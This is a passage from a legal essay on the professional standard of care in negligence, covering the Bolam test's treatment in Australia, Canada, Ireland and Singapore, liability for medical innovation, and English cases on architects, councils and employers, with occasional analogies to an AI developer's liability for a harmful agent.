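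In *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia dismissed Rogers's appeal. Five of the six judges wrote jointly that a responsible body of opinion does not "solely or even primarily" determine the standard of care. They reasoned that a patient's choice to have an operation means little without relevant information, and that a doctor normally needs no special medical skill to disclose a risk. They found it curious to expect Whitaker to know enough to ask the exact question.

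The judges held that a doctor must warn of material risks, using much the same definition of "material" that the UK Supreme Court later adopted in *Montgomery*. A 1 in 14,000 risk could be material because it was the only complication that could leave Whitaker totally blind. The House of Lords had reasoned similarly about the one-eyed mechanic in *Paris*.

### *Naxakis* and the doctors' reaction

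The joint judgment in *Rogers* accepted that professional opinion would often be decisive in disputes about diagnosis and treatment. Justice Gaudron, who wrote separately, saw no legal basis for *Bolam* even in those disputes, and her view prevailed seven years later.

In July 1980 a schoolmate hit twelve-year-old Paraskevas Naxakis on the head with a vinyl school bag, and he collapsed. A neurosurgeon, Jensen, concluded that the blow had caused bleeding around the brain. Some of the boy's symptoms were unusual for such an injury, and he recovered more slowly than Jensen had hoped. He went home after nine days. Two days later an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, burst and left him with permanent physical and intellectual impairments. An angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels, would almost certainly have revealed the aneurysm.

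In *Naxakis v Western General Hospital* (1999), the High Court of Australia ordered a new trial. The trial judge had not let the jury decide the case, because no medical witness had criticised Jensen for not ordering an angiogram or said he would have ordered one himself. Gaudron wrote that the test is not what other doctors say they would have done. There was evidence that the pattern of bleeding could have raised suspicion of another cause, and that an angiogram was the logical response to that suspicion. The jury could decide from this evidence whether it was reasonable not to investigate further.

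A patient could therefore win without an expert willing to condemn the defendant, if experts explained the danger and the available precaution. This particularly helps claimants in small fields, where specialists may be reluctant to criticise one another.

Sappideen writes in *Bolam in Australia* (2010) that *Naxakis* surprised and dismayed doctors, although judges hardly ever rejected the opinions of a defendant's peers. A court could still find that the patient had not proved negligence if the experts showed that several respected views were justifiable. Chief Justice Gleeson of the High Court of Australia acknowledged in *Rosenberg v Percival* (2001) that professional practice would sometimes be the only basis on which a court could reasonably act, but he insisted that the court was responsible for the decision.

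### The Ipp review

Australian doctors lobbied for a change in the law during an insurance crisis. The insurer HIH collapsed in 2001, and the country's largest medical indemnity organisation went into provisional liquidation in 2002. That year Australian governments asked a panel chaired by Justice David Ipp to review the law of negligence and give options for tying the standard of care to a profession's generally accepted practice.

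According to Hearsay, the journal of the Queensland Bar, the panel resisted pressure from doctors to enact the *Bolam* rule unchanged because it was worried about fringe practices that develop in isolation from mainstream medicine. The panel's report cited the example of National Women's Hospital in Auckland, where a gynaecologist had not adequately treated precancerous changes in women's cervixes so that he could study them. Some of the women developed cancer and died. His colleagues' support might have protected him under a literal reading of *Bolam*.

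The panel proposed that doctors should have a defence if their treatment matched an opinion "widely held by a significant number of respected practitioners", unless the court considered that opinion irrational. Support within a single hospital would not be enough. Treasury's *Recommendations to be Implemented on a Nationally Consistent Basis* (2019) shows that the panel proposed this only for medical treatment. Courts would judge other skilled people by what could reasonably be expected of someone with their skill.

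### Section 5O and its exceptions

The New South Wales Parliament extended the defence to all professions. Section 5O of its *Civil Liability Act 2002 No 22* applies only if the defendant was practising a profession and the alleged liability arises from a professional service. The claimant need not have been the defendant's client.

When the service was provided, the way the professional acted must have been "widely accepted" in Australia by peer professional opinion as competent professional practice. Support from abroad is therefore not enough. The surgeons in *Gala*, whose main example was a colleague operating in India, might have struggled to meet this requirement. Acceptance need not be universal, but the Act sets no minimum. As in *De Freitas*, much could depend on whom the court counts as peers.

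If peers hold two conflicting opinions and both are widely accepted, a professional may rely on either, so a claimant cannot defeat the defence just by finding as many experts on the other side. Section 5O resembles Pennsylvania's two-schools defence in this respect, and also in placing the burden of proof on the defendant. Carter Newell's *The Peer Professional Opinion Defence* advises defendants to identify the specific conduct they say was competent and the facts that show its wide acceptance. If the defence fails, the claimant does not automatically win. The law firm Mills Oakley explains that the court then applies the Act's ordinary negligence rules, which include the likelihood of harm.

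A court may also reject a widely accepted opinion that it considers irrational, but the New South Wales Court of Appeal made this difficult in *South Western Sydney Local Health District v Gould* (2018). Robert Gould was eight when he broke his thumb so badly that the bone was exposed. The hospital's doctors gave him one antibiotic, flucloxacillin, but not a second, gentamicin. Madden reports in *A lawyer breaks down the negligence case that has alarmed doctors* that the doctors were following clinical guidelines. According to Turner Freeman's *South Western Sydney Local Health District v Gould [2018] NSWCA 69*, the thumb became infected and gangrenous, and surgeons amputated its tip.

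The trial judge rejected the hospital's expert evidence as irrational. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, partly because the judge had not warned the hospital that he might do this. Hall & Wilcox's *Hospital passes the test on second attempt* adds that the court criticised the judge for interpreting the section with a dictionary instead of considering its context and purpose. Justice Leeming thought it would be exceptional to call a profession's widely held opinion irrational. Sappideen had predicted that judges might use the exception to reject opinions without reliable medical evidence behind them. *Gould* made that harder, at least when the defendant followed published guidelines.

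Section 5P preserves the approach in *Rogers* for warnings. The peer opinion defence does not apply when a professional fails to give a warning, advice or other information about the risk of death or injury from a professional service. LexBlog calls it illogical to treat this information differently from other important information, such as a patient's prognosis, for which peer opinion might still decide the matter. The section also leaves out property, so an engineer who fails to warn of a danger to someone's stock could still rely on the peer opinion defence in section 5O.

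The other five states have similar defences. *What is the value of professional opinion?* (Mahar and Burke, 2011) notes that Victoria and Western Australia exclude unreasonable opinions, whereas New South Wales and the remaining states exclude irrational ones. In Victoria, a judge who finds an opinion unreasonable must give written reasons. The difference resembles the two readings of *Bolitho*, and a judge could more easily call the expert opinion in *Marriott* unreasonable than irrational. But a test that uses the word "unreasonable" can still be hard to meet. In Western Australia, the practice must be so unreasonable that no reasonable health professional could have followed it.

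### Does the defence need an established practice?

Judges in New South Wales disagreed for almost a decade about whether section 5O protects a professional who did something unusual that other experts later approved. In *McKenna v Hunter & New England Local Health District* (2013), a hospital released a man with schizophrenia to a friend, who was to drive him to his mother's home in Victoria. On the way, the man killed the friend, whose relatives sued the hospital for psychiatric harm.

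Experts supported the decision to release him, but a majority of the Court of Appeal held that the hospital had to show it had followed an existing practice. Probably few psychiatrists had a practice for releasing patients into a friend's care for a long car journey, so this reading made the defence least useful in cases that called for the most professional judgement. The High Court of Australia reversed the result in 2014 because the hospital owed the relatives no duty of care. The court did not decide what section 5O meant.

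Brown (2018), in *Sparks v Hobson; Gray v Hobson [2018] NSWCA 29*, reported that two judges criticised the *McKenna* reading as too narrow in a 2018 case about spinal surgery. The problem was less pressing in *Gould*, decided the same year, because the hospital could cite guidelines. Five judges settled the question in *Dean v Pope* (2022). Mr Dean had consulted Dr Pope about abnormal sensations in his right leg. Pope operated on his lower back in 2014, when Dean was 25. According to Chamberlains' *What Does Peer Professional Opinion Mean?* (2022), Dean blamed the operation for back pain, genito-urinary problems and a psychological disorder.

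All five judges rejected the requirement to show an established practice, and Pope's defence succeeded. Mondaq's *Filmalter v Swenson* explains that a court can instead consider how a knowledgeable and experienced practitioner would have assessed the circumstances. *The misunderstanding of Bolam and its impact on the Australian civil liability reform* notes that it was enough for four of the judges that expert witnesses called the defendant's conduct competent, while the fifth also wanted evidence that someone had used the approach before.

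The majority's reading makes sense for unusual cases, since a doctor should not lose a defence merely because a patient's circumstances are rare. But the section requires an opinion that was widely accepted when the doctor acted, and witnesses may first consider the matter when a lawyer asks them about it years later. Justice Nigro had objected in *Gala* to relying on a spontaneous agreement among colleagues. The objection is weaker if the experts can point to principles their profession already used and show how they applied.

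*The standard of care test revisited* (Kim, 2023) treats the dispute as settled in New South Wales, and later courts have applied the decision. Mondaq's *Widely accepted practice in medicine allows for more than one solution* describes a 2025 claim about the examination of a placenta. The experts disagreed on every issue, but the judge found that a wide body of peers would have acted as the defendant did.

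### Who counts as a professional?

Courts usually identify a profession by its typical features, which Sappideen lists as intellectual skill, standards of training and ethics, and some official accreditation. Doctors and lawyers clearly qualify. Australia's official employment statistics also count engineers and information technology workers as professionals, but Sappideen doubts that this classification helps much in interpreting a liability statute. She notes that, unlike law and medicine, many occupations with professional codes have neither especially dependent clients nor a state-recognised monopoly that lets the profession control who may enter it.

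Conventus Law (2017) reports that engineers had argued the defence in several cases, notably in New South Wales, mostly with little success. They may have failed because the section does not cover engineers, or because they lacked evidence that their methods were widely accepted. It is unclear whether software developers qualify. They exercise intellectual skill, but they generally need no licence, and no professional body can stop an incompetent one from working.

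An AI company would also have difficulty using the defence in Victoria and Queensland, where a professional is by definition an individual. A hospital can benefit from the defence when it is answering for its doctors' conduct, and a company might similarly argue that it was answering for its engineers. That argument would be harder to make if the claimant blamed the board's decision to release a model early.

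Justice McHugh of the High Court of Australia gave the reason for protecting professionals when he wrote that medical practice involves fine judgements with heavy consequences, and that lawyers cannot be expected to appreciate what the work is really like. Sappideen replies that other people also work under uncertainty, that professionals earn more for doing so, and that the ordinary negligence test already takes the circumstances into account. Her reply is a persuasive criticism of the statute, but it also means that an AI engineer who makes difficult technical decisions has much the same claim to protection as a surgeon.

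### Canada, Ireland and Singapore

Canada's Supreme Court distinguishes between technical questions and precautions that anyone can understand. In *ter Neuzen v Korn* (1995), a woman had contracted HIV through artificial insemination in January 1985. Her doctor had followed the usual Canadian practice, and doctors did not then generally know that the procedure could transmit the virus. A jury found him negligent, but the Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial. Justice Sopinka held that following a recognised and respectable practice is normally a defence, unless the practice is "fraught with obvious risks". Judges and jurors may find the practice itself negligent if it omits a precaution whose value they can see without clinical expertise.

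In Ireland the leading case is *Dunne v National Maternity Hospital* (1989). The hospital followed its practice of monitoring only one heartbeat when a woman was expecting twins. One twin died and the other, William Dunne, suffered severe brain damage. The Irish Supreme Court ordered a new trial and restated the law. A doctor who followed a general and approved practice is still liable if the claimant proves that it had "inherent defects which ought to be obvious" to anyone who considered it properly. But an honest difference of opinion about which of two treatments is better does not establish negligence. Legal Guide's *Professional Negligence I* adds that an approved practice need not be universal, but a substantial body of reputable practitioners must support it.

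The Canadian and Irish exceptions would probably cover a hospital that never checked its oxygen supply. They are less likely to apply when only specialists can see the defect, as in a dispute about whether a statistical test can detect deception by an AI model.

Singapore stayed closer to English law. In *Khoo James v Gunapathy* (2002), doctors had used radiosurgery, a concentrated dose of radiation, on a small nodule in a patient's brain, and she suffered severe disabilities. Experts disagreed about whether the nodule was a tumour or scar tissue. The trial judge found for the patient, but the Court of Appeal reversed. It applied *Bolam* and *Bolitho* to diagnosis, treatment and advice. It required judges to check that the defence experts had weighed the risks and benefits and reached a conclusion that was internally consistent and did not contradict proven facts.

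The same court adopted a version of *Montgomery* for medical advice in *Hii Chii Kok v Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien* (2017), but kept the existing test for diagnosis and treatment. In advice cases, a court would ask whether the missing information was material to the patient, whether the doctor had it, and whether the doctor was justified in withholding it. Surgeons had removed part of the claimant's pancreas because they suspected tumours. There were none, but he lost his claim.

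Doctors worried that they would have to overload patients with information to protect themselves. Singapore's Parliament responded with a new section 37 of the Civil Law Act, in force since July 2022. Peer opinion again sets the standard for medical advice, but that opinion must be logical and must require doctors to give patients the information they would reasonably need for an informed decision, unless there is a reasonable justification for withholding it.

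| Law | Who decides what care requires | Professional support the defendant needs | When that support fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian common law, which still governs warnings of death or injury in New South Wales | The court | No fixed amount, since support is only evidence | The court finds the conduct unreasonable |
| New South Wales, section 5O | Peers, subject to the court | Wide acceptance in Australia | The opinion is irrational |
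| Victoria | Peers, subject to the court | Wide acceptance by a significant number of respected practitioners | The opinion is unreasonable |
| Canada | The profession on technical questions | A recognised and respectable practice | The practice has obvious risks |
| Ireland | The profession, subject to the court | A substantial body of reputable practitioners | The practice has obvious inherent defects |
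| Singapore, diagnosis and treatment | The profession, subject to the court | A respectable body of opinion | The opinion is not logical |
| Singapore, medical advice since July 2022 | The profession, within limits set by statute | A respectable body of opinion | The opinion is illogical or neglects what the patient needs to know |

The burden of proof could matter as much as any of these formulas. Claimants in Canada, Ireland and Singapore must prove negligence, whereas a defendant who relies on section 5O must prove wide acceptance. In a new field, nobody may know how many competent people accept a method, so the defendant may be unable to establish the defence even if most colleagues would have approved.

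## New methods with no settled practice behind them, 1767 to 2016

The first person to use a new method cannot prove that competent colleagues already use it. At most, some may agree that it is worth trying. If every departure from accepted practice were negligent, anyone who tried a new method would risk liability, but patients still need protection from careless experiments.

### A healing leg and a dislocated elbow

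Slater, the plaintiff in *Slater v Baker and Stapleton* (1767), had broken both bones in one leg. A surgeon set it, and after nine weeks Slater could walk with crutches and had formed callus, the new bone that joins a fracture. He sent for an apothecary, Stapleton, to take off the bandage. Stapleton had him call in Baker, who had been first surgeon at St Bartholomew's Hospital for twenty years.

The law report, reprinted in Paris and Fonblanque's *Medical Jurisprudence*, Volume 3, describes Baker and Stapleton's third visit to Slater. Baker took Slater's foot in both hands and nodded to Stapleton, who had the leg on his knee, and the callus cracked. Baker said Slater must go through "the operation of extension". He also fitted a heavy, toothed steel device that stretched the leg. Three or four months later Slater was still very ill.

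Other surgeons testified that the way to straighten a crooked leg was to compress it, not stretch it, and that they would not break callus without the patient's consent. The jury awarded Slater £500, and the Court of Common Pleas upheld the award. The judges accepted that Baker was eminent and skilful. But as far as they could tell, nobody had used the instrument before, so they considered using it rash and reasoned that "he who acts rashly acts ignorantly".

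Taken literally, that would make every first use of an instrument negligent. But the facts were much worse than a first use alone, because Slater's leg was healing, he was in no pain and he had not agreed to the procedure. Bal and Brenner (2008) trace the professional standard to the judges' phrase "the usage and law of surgeons", but in the case report the phrase refers to the surgeons' practice of obtaining consent. The judges added that a patient should know what is about to happen so that he can "take courage". They did not say how they would have ruled if Slater had agreed to try the device.

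A century later, a New York court tried to say when a surgeon may use a new method. In June 1866 a horse threw Levantia Carpenter, dislocating her elbow. Dr Zara Blake laid the arm on a pillow and relied on cold water to keep down the inflammation, but did not use a sling. The joint became stiff and the arm almost useless. Surgeons disagreed about whether a sling was necessary, and Blake argued that the jury therefore could not find him negligent for omitting it.

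In *Carpenter v. Blake* (1871), the New York Supreme Court, which is not the state's highest court, rejected that argument. Justice Mullin held that the jury could weigh the surgeons' reasons for and against the sling. Pennsylvania later decided the opposite in *Remley*. Mullin also held that surgeons who depart from an established treatment do so "at their peril". They have a defence if other surgeons have already used the new method successfully in enough substantially similar cases to show that it is safe. If no established treatment exists, the patient has to trust the surgeon's skill and experience.

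Blake's lawyers objected that medicine could not progress under such a rule. Mullin thought this danger more apparent than real, and said the rule protected the community against "reckless experiments". The objection is stronger than he thought. His rule protects surgeons who adopt a method after others have proved it, but those others have to try it first, and they would be liable for a bad result however good their reasons.

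The case continued after Mullin's judgment, and in 1878 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, affirmed a later judgment for Carpenter on more ordinary grounds. The jury could have found that Blake never put the bones back in place, or that he carelessly left the arm with nothing to hold it there.

Later American courts paid more attention to the doctor's reasons. In *Staloch v. Holm* (1907), the Minnesota Supreme Court quoted *Vaughan v. Menlove* for the rule that acting on one's best judgement is normally no defence, but distinguished matters that rest on "pure theory, judgment, and opinion" from that rule. In *Hood v. Phillips* (1977), the Texas Supreme Court asked whether a prudent doctor would have used the treatment given what was known at the time. Under that test, the first surgeon to try a method can win a lawsuit over a bad result if the evidence for trying it was good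 enough.

### A thousand patients without an injury

English judges had a similar starting point, because *Hunter v Hanley* had established in 1955 that a treatment is not negligent merely because it is unusual. In *Hepworth v Kerr*, which the Medical Law Reports published in 1995, Mr Justice McKinnon considered the case of a doctor who had used his own technique for years without properly testing it.

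Dr Kerr, an anaesthetist, lowered patients' blood pressure during ear operations to reduce bleeding. Doctors had long used milder versions of this technique, but Kerr reduced the systolic pressure, the higher figure in a blood pressure reading, to 40 and sometimes to 20, when a normal figure is about 120. Andrew Jones (2002), in *Profound hypotension*, reports that Kerr did this more than 1,000 times without ill effects and published an article about it. In 1979 he kept a patient named Hepworth at 40 or lower for one and a half to two hours. The blood supply to Hepworth's spinal cord failed, leaving him paraplegic and incontinent.

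Hepworth won. According to Jones, the experts said that this operation did not need such low blood pressure, and that a higher pressure would have helped the surgeon to find and close bleeding vessels. Kerr had not discussed the matter with the surgeon. He knew the technique was risky but did not ask for Hepworth's informed consent, and he made no allowance for Hepworth's smoking and high blood pressure. His monitoring was inadequate even by the standards of 1979. The article contained no scientific data, and other anaesthetists had not adopted the technique.

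Kerr's 1,000 patients are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Jones uses a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, under which something that has not happened in *n* cases could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. For 1,000 cases the limit is 0.3 per cent, or about 1 in 330. If the risk of paralysis were that high, an anaesthetist would still have about a 5 per cent chance of treating 1,000 patients without paralysing anyone. The calculation also assumes that the next patient resembles the earlier ones and that the anaesthetist would have noticed any injuries. The same limits apply to a developer that relies on 1,000 uneventful trials of an AI agent, especially if customers use the agent differently from the testers.

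Jones declares an interest, because he used very low blood pressure himself during operations to remove large tumours from the eye. These operations were impossible without it. Two hospital units had treated about 500 patients without a serious complication, so the rule of three gave a limit of 0.6 per cent on the risk. Jones told patients they had a 0.5 per cent chance of complications such as death or brain damage, and they could choose to have the eye removed instead. The 0.6 per cent limit is twice Kerr's, but the risk is easier to justify because the patients had much more to gain and had agreed to it.

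### An untried drug for a fatal disease

In *Simms v An NHS Trust* (2002), also called *Simms v Simms*, two families asked the High Court to let surgeons infuse a drug, pentosan polysulphate, directly into their children's brains. No one had yet used this treatment on a patient. Jonathan Simms, aged 18, and a girl of 16 had probable variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease linked to infected cattle, and neither could make decisions about treatment.

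The main evidence came from experiments on animals infected with scrapie, a related disease. Dr Doh-ura, a Japanese neuropathologist, had found that untreated mice died after about 52 days, while mice that started a moderate dose on day 42 lived for about 72 days. At higher doses some dogs had seizures, and five died within a week. The English surgeon who was willing to treat the two patients proposed to start at 3 per cent of the higher dose and increase it gradually, watching for bleeding. He put the risk of a haemorrhage at no more than 5 per cent.

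A neurologist, Dr Knight, cautiously supported him. Another, Professor Will, wrote that the treatment was not, on balance, in the patients' best interests. But Will had believed that the mice were still free of symptoms when treatment began, whereas Doh-ura testified that they had shown signs of illness by about day 35. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, thought Will would have been less pessimistic if he had known this.

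Butler-Sloss said that the *Bolam* test "ought not to be allowed to inhibit medical progress", since nobody could have introduced penicillin or heart transplants if doctors had needed an existing practice to follow. She found that a responsible body of opinion supported trying the drug, although no doctor had yet given it to a patient in this way. She solved the innovator's problem by asking whether competent experts would support the decision to try, much as the New South Wales court did in *Dean v Pope* twenty years later. But the support was very thin, consisting mainly of one surgeon, one hesitant neurologist and a Japanese researcher who was about to try the drug on his own patients.

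The judge also had to decide whether treatment was in the patients' best interests. They would certainly die without it, there was no alternative, and she thought they had "very little to lose". She gave great weight to the families' informed wishes and declared the treatment lawful, accepting a 5 per cent risk of haemorrhage. Kerr could not justify a risk that was probably far smaller, because his patient did not need the technique.

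Her decision did not require any hospital to provide the treatment, and the surgeon's own hospital refused on the day she gave judgment. The Independent's *Father's legal fight wins son time, but raises ethical issues* reported that, eight months on, Jonathan's condition appeared to have stabilised without the bleeding that experts had feared. He remained bedbound. One patient's survival is weak evidence that the drug worked, because the disease progresses at very different speeds in different patients.

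The newspaper also wrote that Butler-Sloss had dismissed the advice of two official committees, one of which saw "no rational basis" for the drug. The appendix to her judgment suggests that she learned of this advice only after she had decided. The advice might not have changed the result, but a court that relies on so few experts can easily miss an important objection.

### Consent and people who never agreed

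In *Hepworth* and *Simms*, the courts gave more weight to how the doctor reached the decision than to whether other doctors did the same. The doctor had to have a reason to expect a benefit large enough to justify the risk, know the available evidence, and be in a position to notice if something went wrong. Consent does not replace these requirements, because a patient cannot make a sensible choice about a danger that the doctor has not tried to measure.

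Consent still matters a great deal. Slater could have refused to let Baker stretch his leg. Jonathan Simms could not decide for himself, but the judge, Butler-Sloss, considered what he would probably have wanted and whether the treatment was good for him. But in the invented AI case, nobody asked the warehouse owner to accept the risk, and a customer who agrees to use an experimental agent cannot accept it for the owner. The owner also had stock to lose and nothing to gain, so the argument that persuaded Butler-Sloss does not apply. The developer cannot rely on consent, though it can still use careful testing and monitoring to show that it acted reasonably.

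### Lord Saatchi's Medical Innovation Bill

In 2014 Lord Saatchi, an advertising executive and member of the House of Lords, proposed a new defence for doctors in England and Wales. Under his Medical Innovation Bill, in the version quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, a doctor who departed from accepted treatments would not be negligent if the decision was made "responsibly". The requirements included consulting at least one suitably qualified colleague. The bill also preserved the *Bolam* test, so Lord Pannick, speaking in a debate, understood it to give doctors two separate defences (Parallel Parliament, 2015).

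Some arguments for the bill misstated the law. One claim in the June 2014 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2014) was that any deviation from standard procedure could be negligent, so the law was a barrier to curing cancer. *Hunter v Hanley* had rejected that rule almost sixty years earlier.

Saatchi had a better argument about uncertainty. He told the Lords that he did not want the "mere possibility of later litigation" to deter doctors, as Parallel Parliament records. Under *Bolam*, doctors who try something new cannot be sure until a trial whether a judge will accept their supporters as a responsible body. The bill would have let them secure a defence in advance by following set steps. *Saatchi Bill will stifle explosion of NHS litigation*, an article in Solicitors Journal, supported the bill and stressed the needs of patients with rare diseases for whom randomised trials are not an option.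 Treatments for these patients may never build up the run of successes that Mullin required in *Carpenter*. Lord Woolf, the former Lord Chief Justice who had criticised the courts' deference to doctors, also backed the bill.

Opponents replied that doctors did not need the bill. The Medical Protection Society's *Medical Innovation Bill* (2014) said that the law already allowed responsible doctors to innovate. This is persuasive because the society helps doctors who face negligence claims and so had good reason to welcome a new defence. According to Solicitors Journal's *Former Lord Chief Justice unable to substantiate argument for Medical Innovation Bill*, a spokesperson for injury lawyers knew of no reported case in which a patient had alleged negligence after a doctor innovated. *Hepworth* was arguably such a case, but Kerr lost because of how he had used his technique. The lack of cases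 does not prove that doctors were unafraid, since doctors too afraid to innovate would not be sued for innovating. But the bill's supporters offered little evidence of such fear.

The more serious objection was that the bill removed a safeguard. The barrister Nigel Poole told the Law Gazette that it would protect a doctor "even when no other doctor would support the treatment actually given". The bill required a doctor to consult a colleague but not to obtain that colleague's support, so even the thin support in *Simms* would have been more than it required. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Medical Innovation Bill*, a joint briefing by research bodies, added that the bill did not provide adequately for follow-up or data collection. Without these, doctors could have repeated Kerr's mistake of using a technique many times without learning how safe it was. The briefing also said the bill would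 do nothing about funding, regulation and training, which it called important obstacles to innovation.

The House of Lords passed the bill in January 2015, but the House of Commons never debated it, according to Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC). The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Access to Medical Treatments (Innovation) Bill will not serve healthcare professionals* reports that the Liberal Democrats, then part of the coalition government, vetoed it in March. Chris Heaton-Harris, a member of Parliament, introduced a similar bill later that year. In January 2016, AvMA (2016), a charity for injured patients, announced that he had agreed to withdraw the bill's negligence clauses after a campaign by patients' groups and others.

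The resulting *Access to Medical Treatments (Innovation) Act 2016* therefore gives doctors no new defence. It allows but does not require the government to set up a database of innovative treatments in England and their results. Its main sections take effect only when a minister chooses a date. A good database could help doctors who try a treatment later, because they would at least know what had happened to the first doctor's patient. In *Postscript to the Medical Innovation Bill*, Miola thought the proposal's biggest problem was that there was little demand for it.

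## Professions, employers and software makers outside medicine, 1968 to today

English judges apply the *Bolam* test to many skilled occupations besides medicine. Gregson, in *Errors of Judgment and the Reasonable Person*, gives the example of *Luxmoore-May v Messenger May Baverstock* (1990), in which a valuer put two oil paintings at £30 to £50. They sold at auction for £840, then resold for more than £88,000 after someone suggested that George Stubbs had painted them. The owner sued and lost. Lord Justice Slade said that the standard of care allows for "differing views, and even a wrong view".

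The test extends beyond the learned professions. In 2011 the High Court applied it to tree inspectors in *Bowen (A Child) & Ors v The National Trust* (The National Archives), after a falling branch had killed one child and injured others on a school trip. But the judge used ordinary negligence principles for the claims about the Trust's own systems and training. In a claim against an AI developer, a court could likewise apply the test to the engineers' technical judgements and ordinary negligence principles to the company's management.

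### Yellow clothes and locked windows

In July 2000 the Court of Appeal considered the limits of the test twice within a fortnight. One case, *Michael Hyde & Associates Ltd v J.d. Williams & Company Ltd* (2000), which lawyers usually cite by its 2001 report as *J D Williams*, concerned a mail-order company that stored clothes in two converted cotton mills. British Gas offered heaters that burned gas in the air they blew into the building, but its quotation disclaimed liability for any discoloration of materials. When the architects' project engineer asked about the disclaimer, a British Gas salesman told him that it was a standard clause and that similar installations had caused no trouble. The project engineer passed this on to the client's engineer, and they went ahead with the heaters. Within months the clothes were turning yellow, because the fumes reacted with chemicals in the packaging.

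The architects said that nobody in their profession had heard of this reaction, and a search of the architectural and heating literature found no mention of it. The trial judge still found them negligent and awarded £365,325. According to Building Law Monthly's *Architects, Breach of Duty and Causation*, the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence because *Bolam* does not govern every professional negligence claim, but it set aside the award because the evidence did not show that the negligence had caused the loss. Lord Justice Ward thought that deciding whether to accept a salesman's reassurance took no special architectural skill. Lord Justice Sedley thought *Bolam* suited a professional's deliberate choice between known options, but not an oversight.

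Sedley also sat in *Adams v Rhymney Valley District Council*. In 1989, while refurbishing its 9,000 homes, the council had fitted windows that locked with a removable key. Law Gazette's *Landlord and tenant* explains that Mr and Mrs Adams kept the windows locked to keep burglars out and stop their three small children from falling. They hung the keys downstairs. One night in October 1991 the house caught fire, Mrs Adams could not open the bedroom window, and the children died.

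A member of the council's housing staff had chosen the window locks without consulting the fire service, the police or the British Standards. According to *Building*, handles with a release button were already well known. A fire officer and two other experts criticised the council's choice, but an architect, an engineer and a surveyor thought it best to lock a window of that size if there were small children around.

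Sedley would have found the council negligent because nobody there had considered whether a key might trap people, or compared it with a button. The other two judges disagreed, asking whether a skilled person could reasonably have made the same choice rather than how the council had made it. The council could therefore rely on *Bolam* even though it had no professional qualifications and had never thought the question through.

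Sedley had the better account of why courts defer to professionals, because the council had exercised no professional judgement. But his approach might not have helped the parents, who would still have had to prove that proper advice would have led the council to choose a different lock, and three of the six experts supported the one it chose. Another council made the opposite choice and refused a mother's request for window locks because of the fire risk, and her small son fell out of a window, as Building's *Stevens v Blaenau Gwent County Borough Council* reports. That council was not liable either, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *No liability for council over window locks*.

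Under the majority's rule in *Adams*, a developer that had never read the research against its methods could defend itself by showing that competent researchers who had read it would still have released the agent. The developer's position would be weaker than the council's, because most councils and builders in the country had chosen the same kind of window as the council. The rule also fits badly with *Ebanks-Blake* (2025), in which an expert's reasons did not help a surgeon who had not thought of them himself.

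Sedley's distinction reappeared in a 2014 case about a flood in a London apartment building. The pumps had stopped and the upper pipes had partly drained, so restarting the pumps caused a pressure surge that burst the pipes. The engineers who designed the system argued that none of the leading British firms had identified this danger. Estates Gazette's *199 Knightsbridge Development Ltd v WSP UK Ltd* reports the judge's view that there is probably no room for *Bolam* when the whole profession has failed to foresee a risk. Engineers who have never considered a danger have no opinion about it for a court to respect. The judge thought the designers should have realised that such surges were possible. However, The National Archives' *199 Knightsbridge Development Ltd v WSP UK Ltd* records a pump salesman's evidence that engineers did not normally specify anti-surge valves at the time. The claim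 failed because the owner could not prove that it would have followed advice to fit the valves.

### The prudent employer

Employers face a different test. In *Buck v Nottinghamshire Healthcare NHS Trust* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that *Bolam* did not determine whether a hospital had breached its duty to its own staff. The usual test for employers comes from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a claim by the widow of a factory worker who had died of cancer after years of contact with oil.

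Mr Justice Swanwick asked what a reasonable and prudent employer would do, "taking positive thought for the safety of his workers". An employer may follow a general practice that has worked without mishap for a substantial period, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad. If knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date with it and not be too slow to apply it. An employer that knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions. All employers must also weigh the risk against the precautions, as the House of Lords had required in *Morris v West Hartlepool*.

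Mr Justice Mustill applied this rule to shipyard workers with damaged hearing in *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984). Shipyards had always left workers unprotected against noise. This practice had never been without mishap, but for decades everyone had regarded deafness as part of the job. Mustill held that employers are not liable for a risk that people at the time consider an inescapable feature of the industry. They can become liable when attitudes, knowledge or technology change. He thought the shipyards had become liable by 1963, when the government published the booklet *Noise and the Worker*, so the workers recovered only for damage after that. He accepted that an employer cannot excuse itself just by proving that others were equally negligent, but he thought courts should be slow to blame it "for not ploughing a lone furrow".

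Mustill was more patient with employers than Hand had been with the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*. He also warned against hindsight, because the documents lawyers select for a trial were once part of "a flood of print" that no employer could read in full.

### *Baker v Quantum*

The UK Supreme Court's *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011) concerned noise that was less obviously dangerous. Mrs Baker started work at a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, when she was fifteen. For eighteen years the noise there averaged about 85 decibels over the working day. It slightly damaged her hearing and contributed to her tinnitus, a ringing in the ears. At trial, Judge Inglis valued the harm at £5,000.

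A government code of practice published in 1972 limited workers' exposure to noise to 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. The energy of a sound doubles with every three extra decibels, so noise at 90 decibels carries about three times as much energy as noise at 85. The code warned that its limits were not "guaranteed to remove all risk", because some people's hearing is unusually vulnerable. From 1976 a British Standard made it possible to estimate how many workers would lose hearing. Its tables showed that forty years at 85 decibels would cause substantial hearing loss by the age of sixty in about an extra 5 per cent of workers. The figure was 4 per cent at 84 decibels and 6 per cent at 86, so there was no obvious scientific point at which to set the limit.

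The parties agreed that noise below 90 decibels harmed some workers but disagreed about when a reasonable employer should have stopped accepting that risk. Inglis thought an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when a government consultation made the terms of a new European directive generally known. He allowed employers two more years to introduce ear protection, until the start of 1990, when new regulations came into force. Mrs Baker's employer was therefore not in breach.

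Inglis treated two larger employers differently. Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had understood by early 1983 that they should do something about noise below 90 decibels, so he held that they were in breach from the start of 1985. The Court of Appeal chose earlier dates and moved Quantum, the company Mrs Baker was suing, into the better-informed group. It also awarded her two-thirds of the £5,000 under the Factories Act. The Supreme Court restored Inglis's decision by three votes to two.

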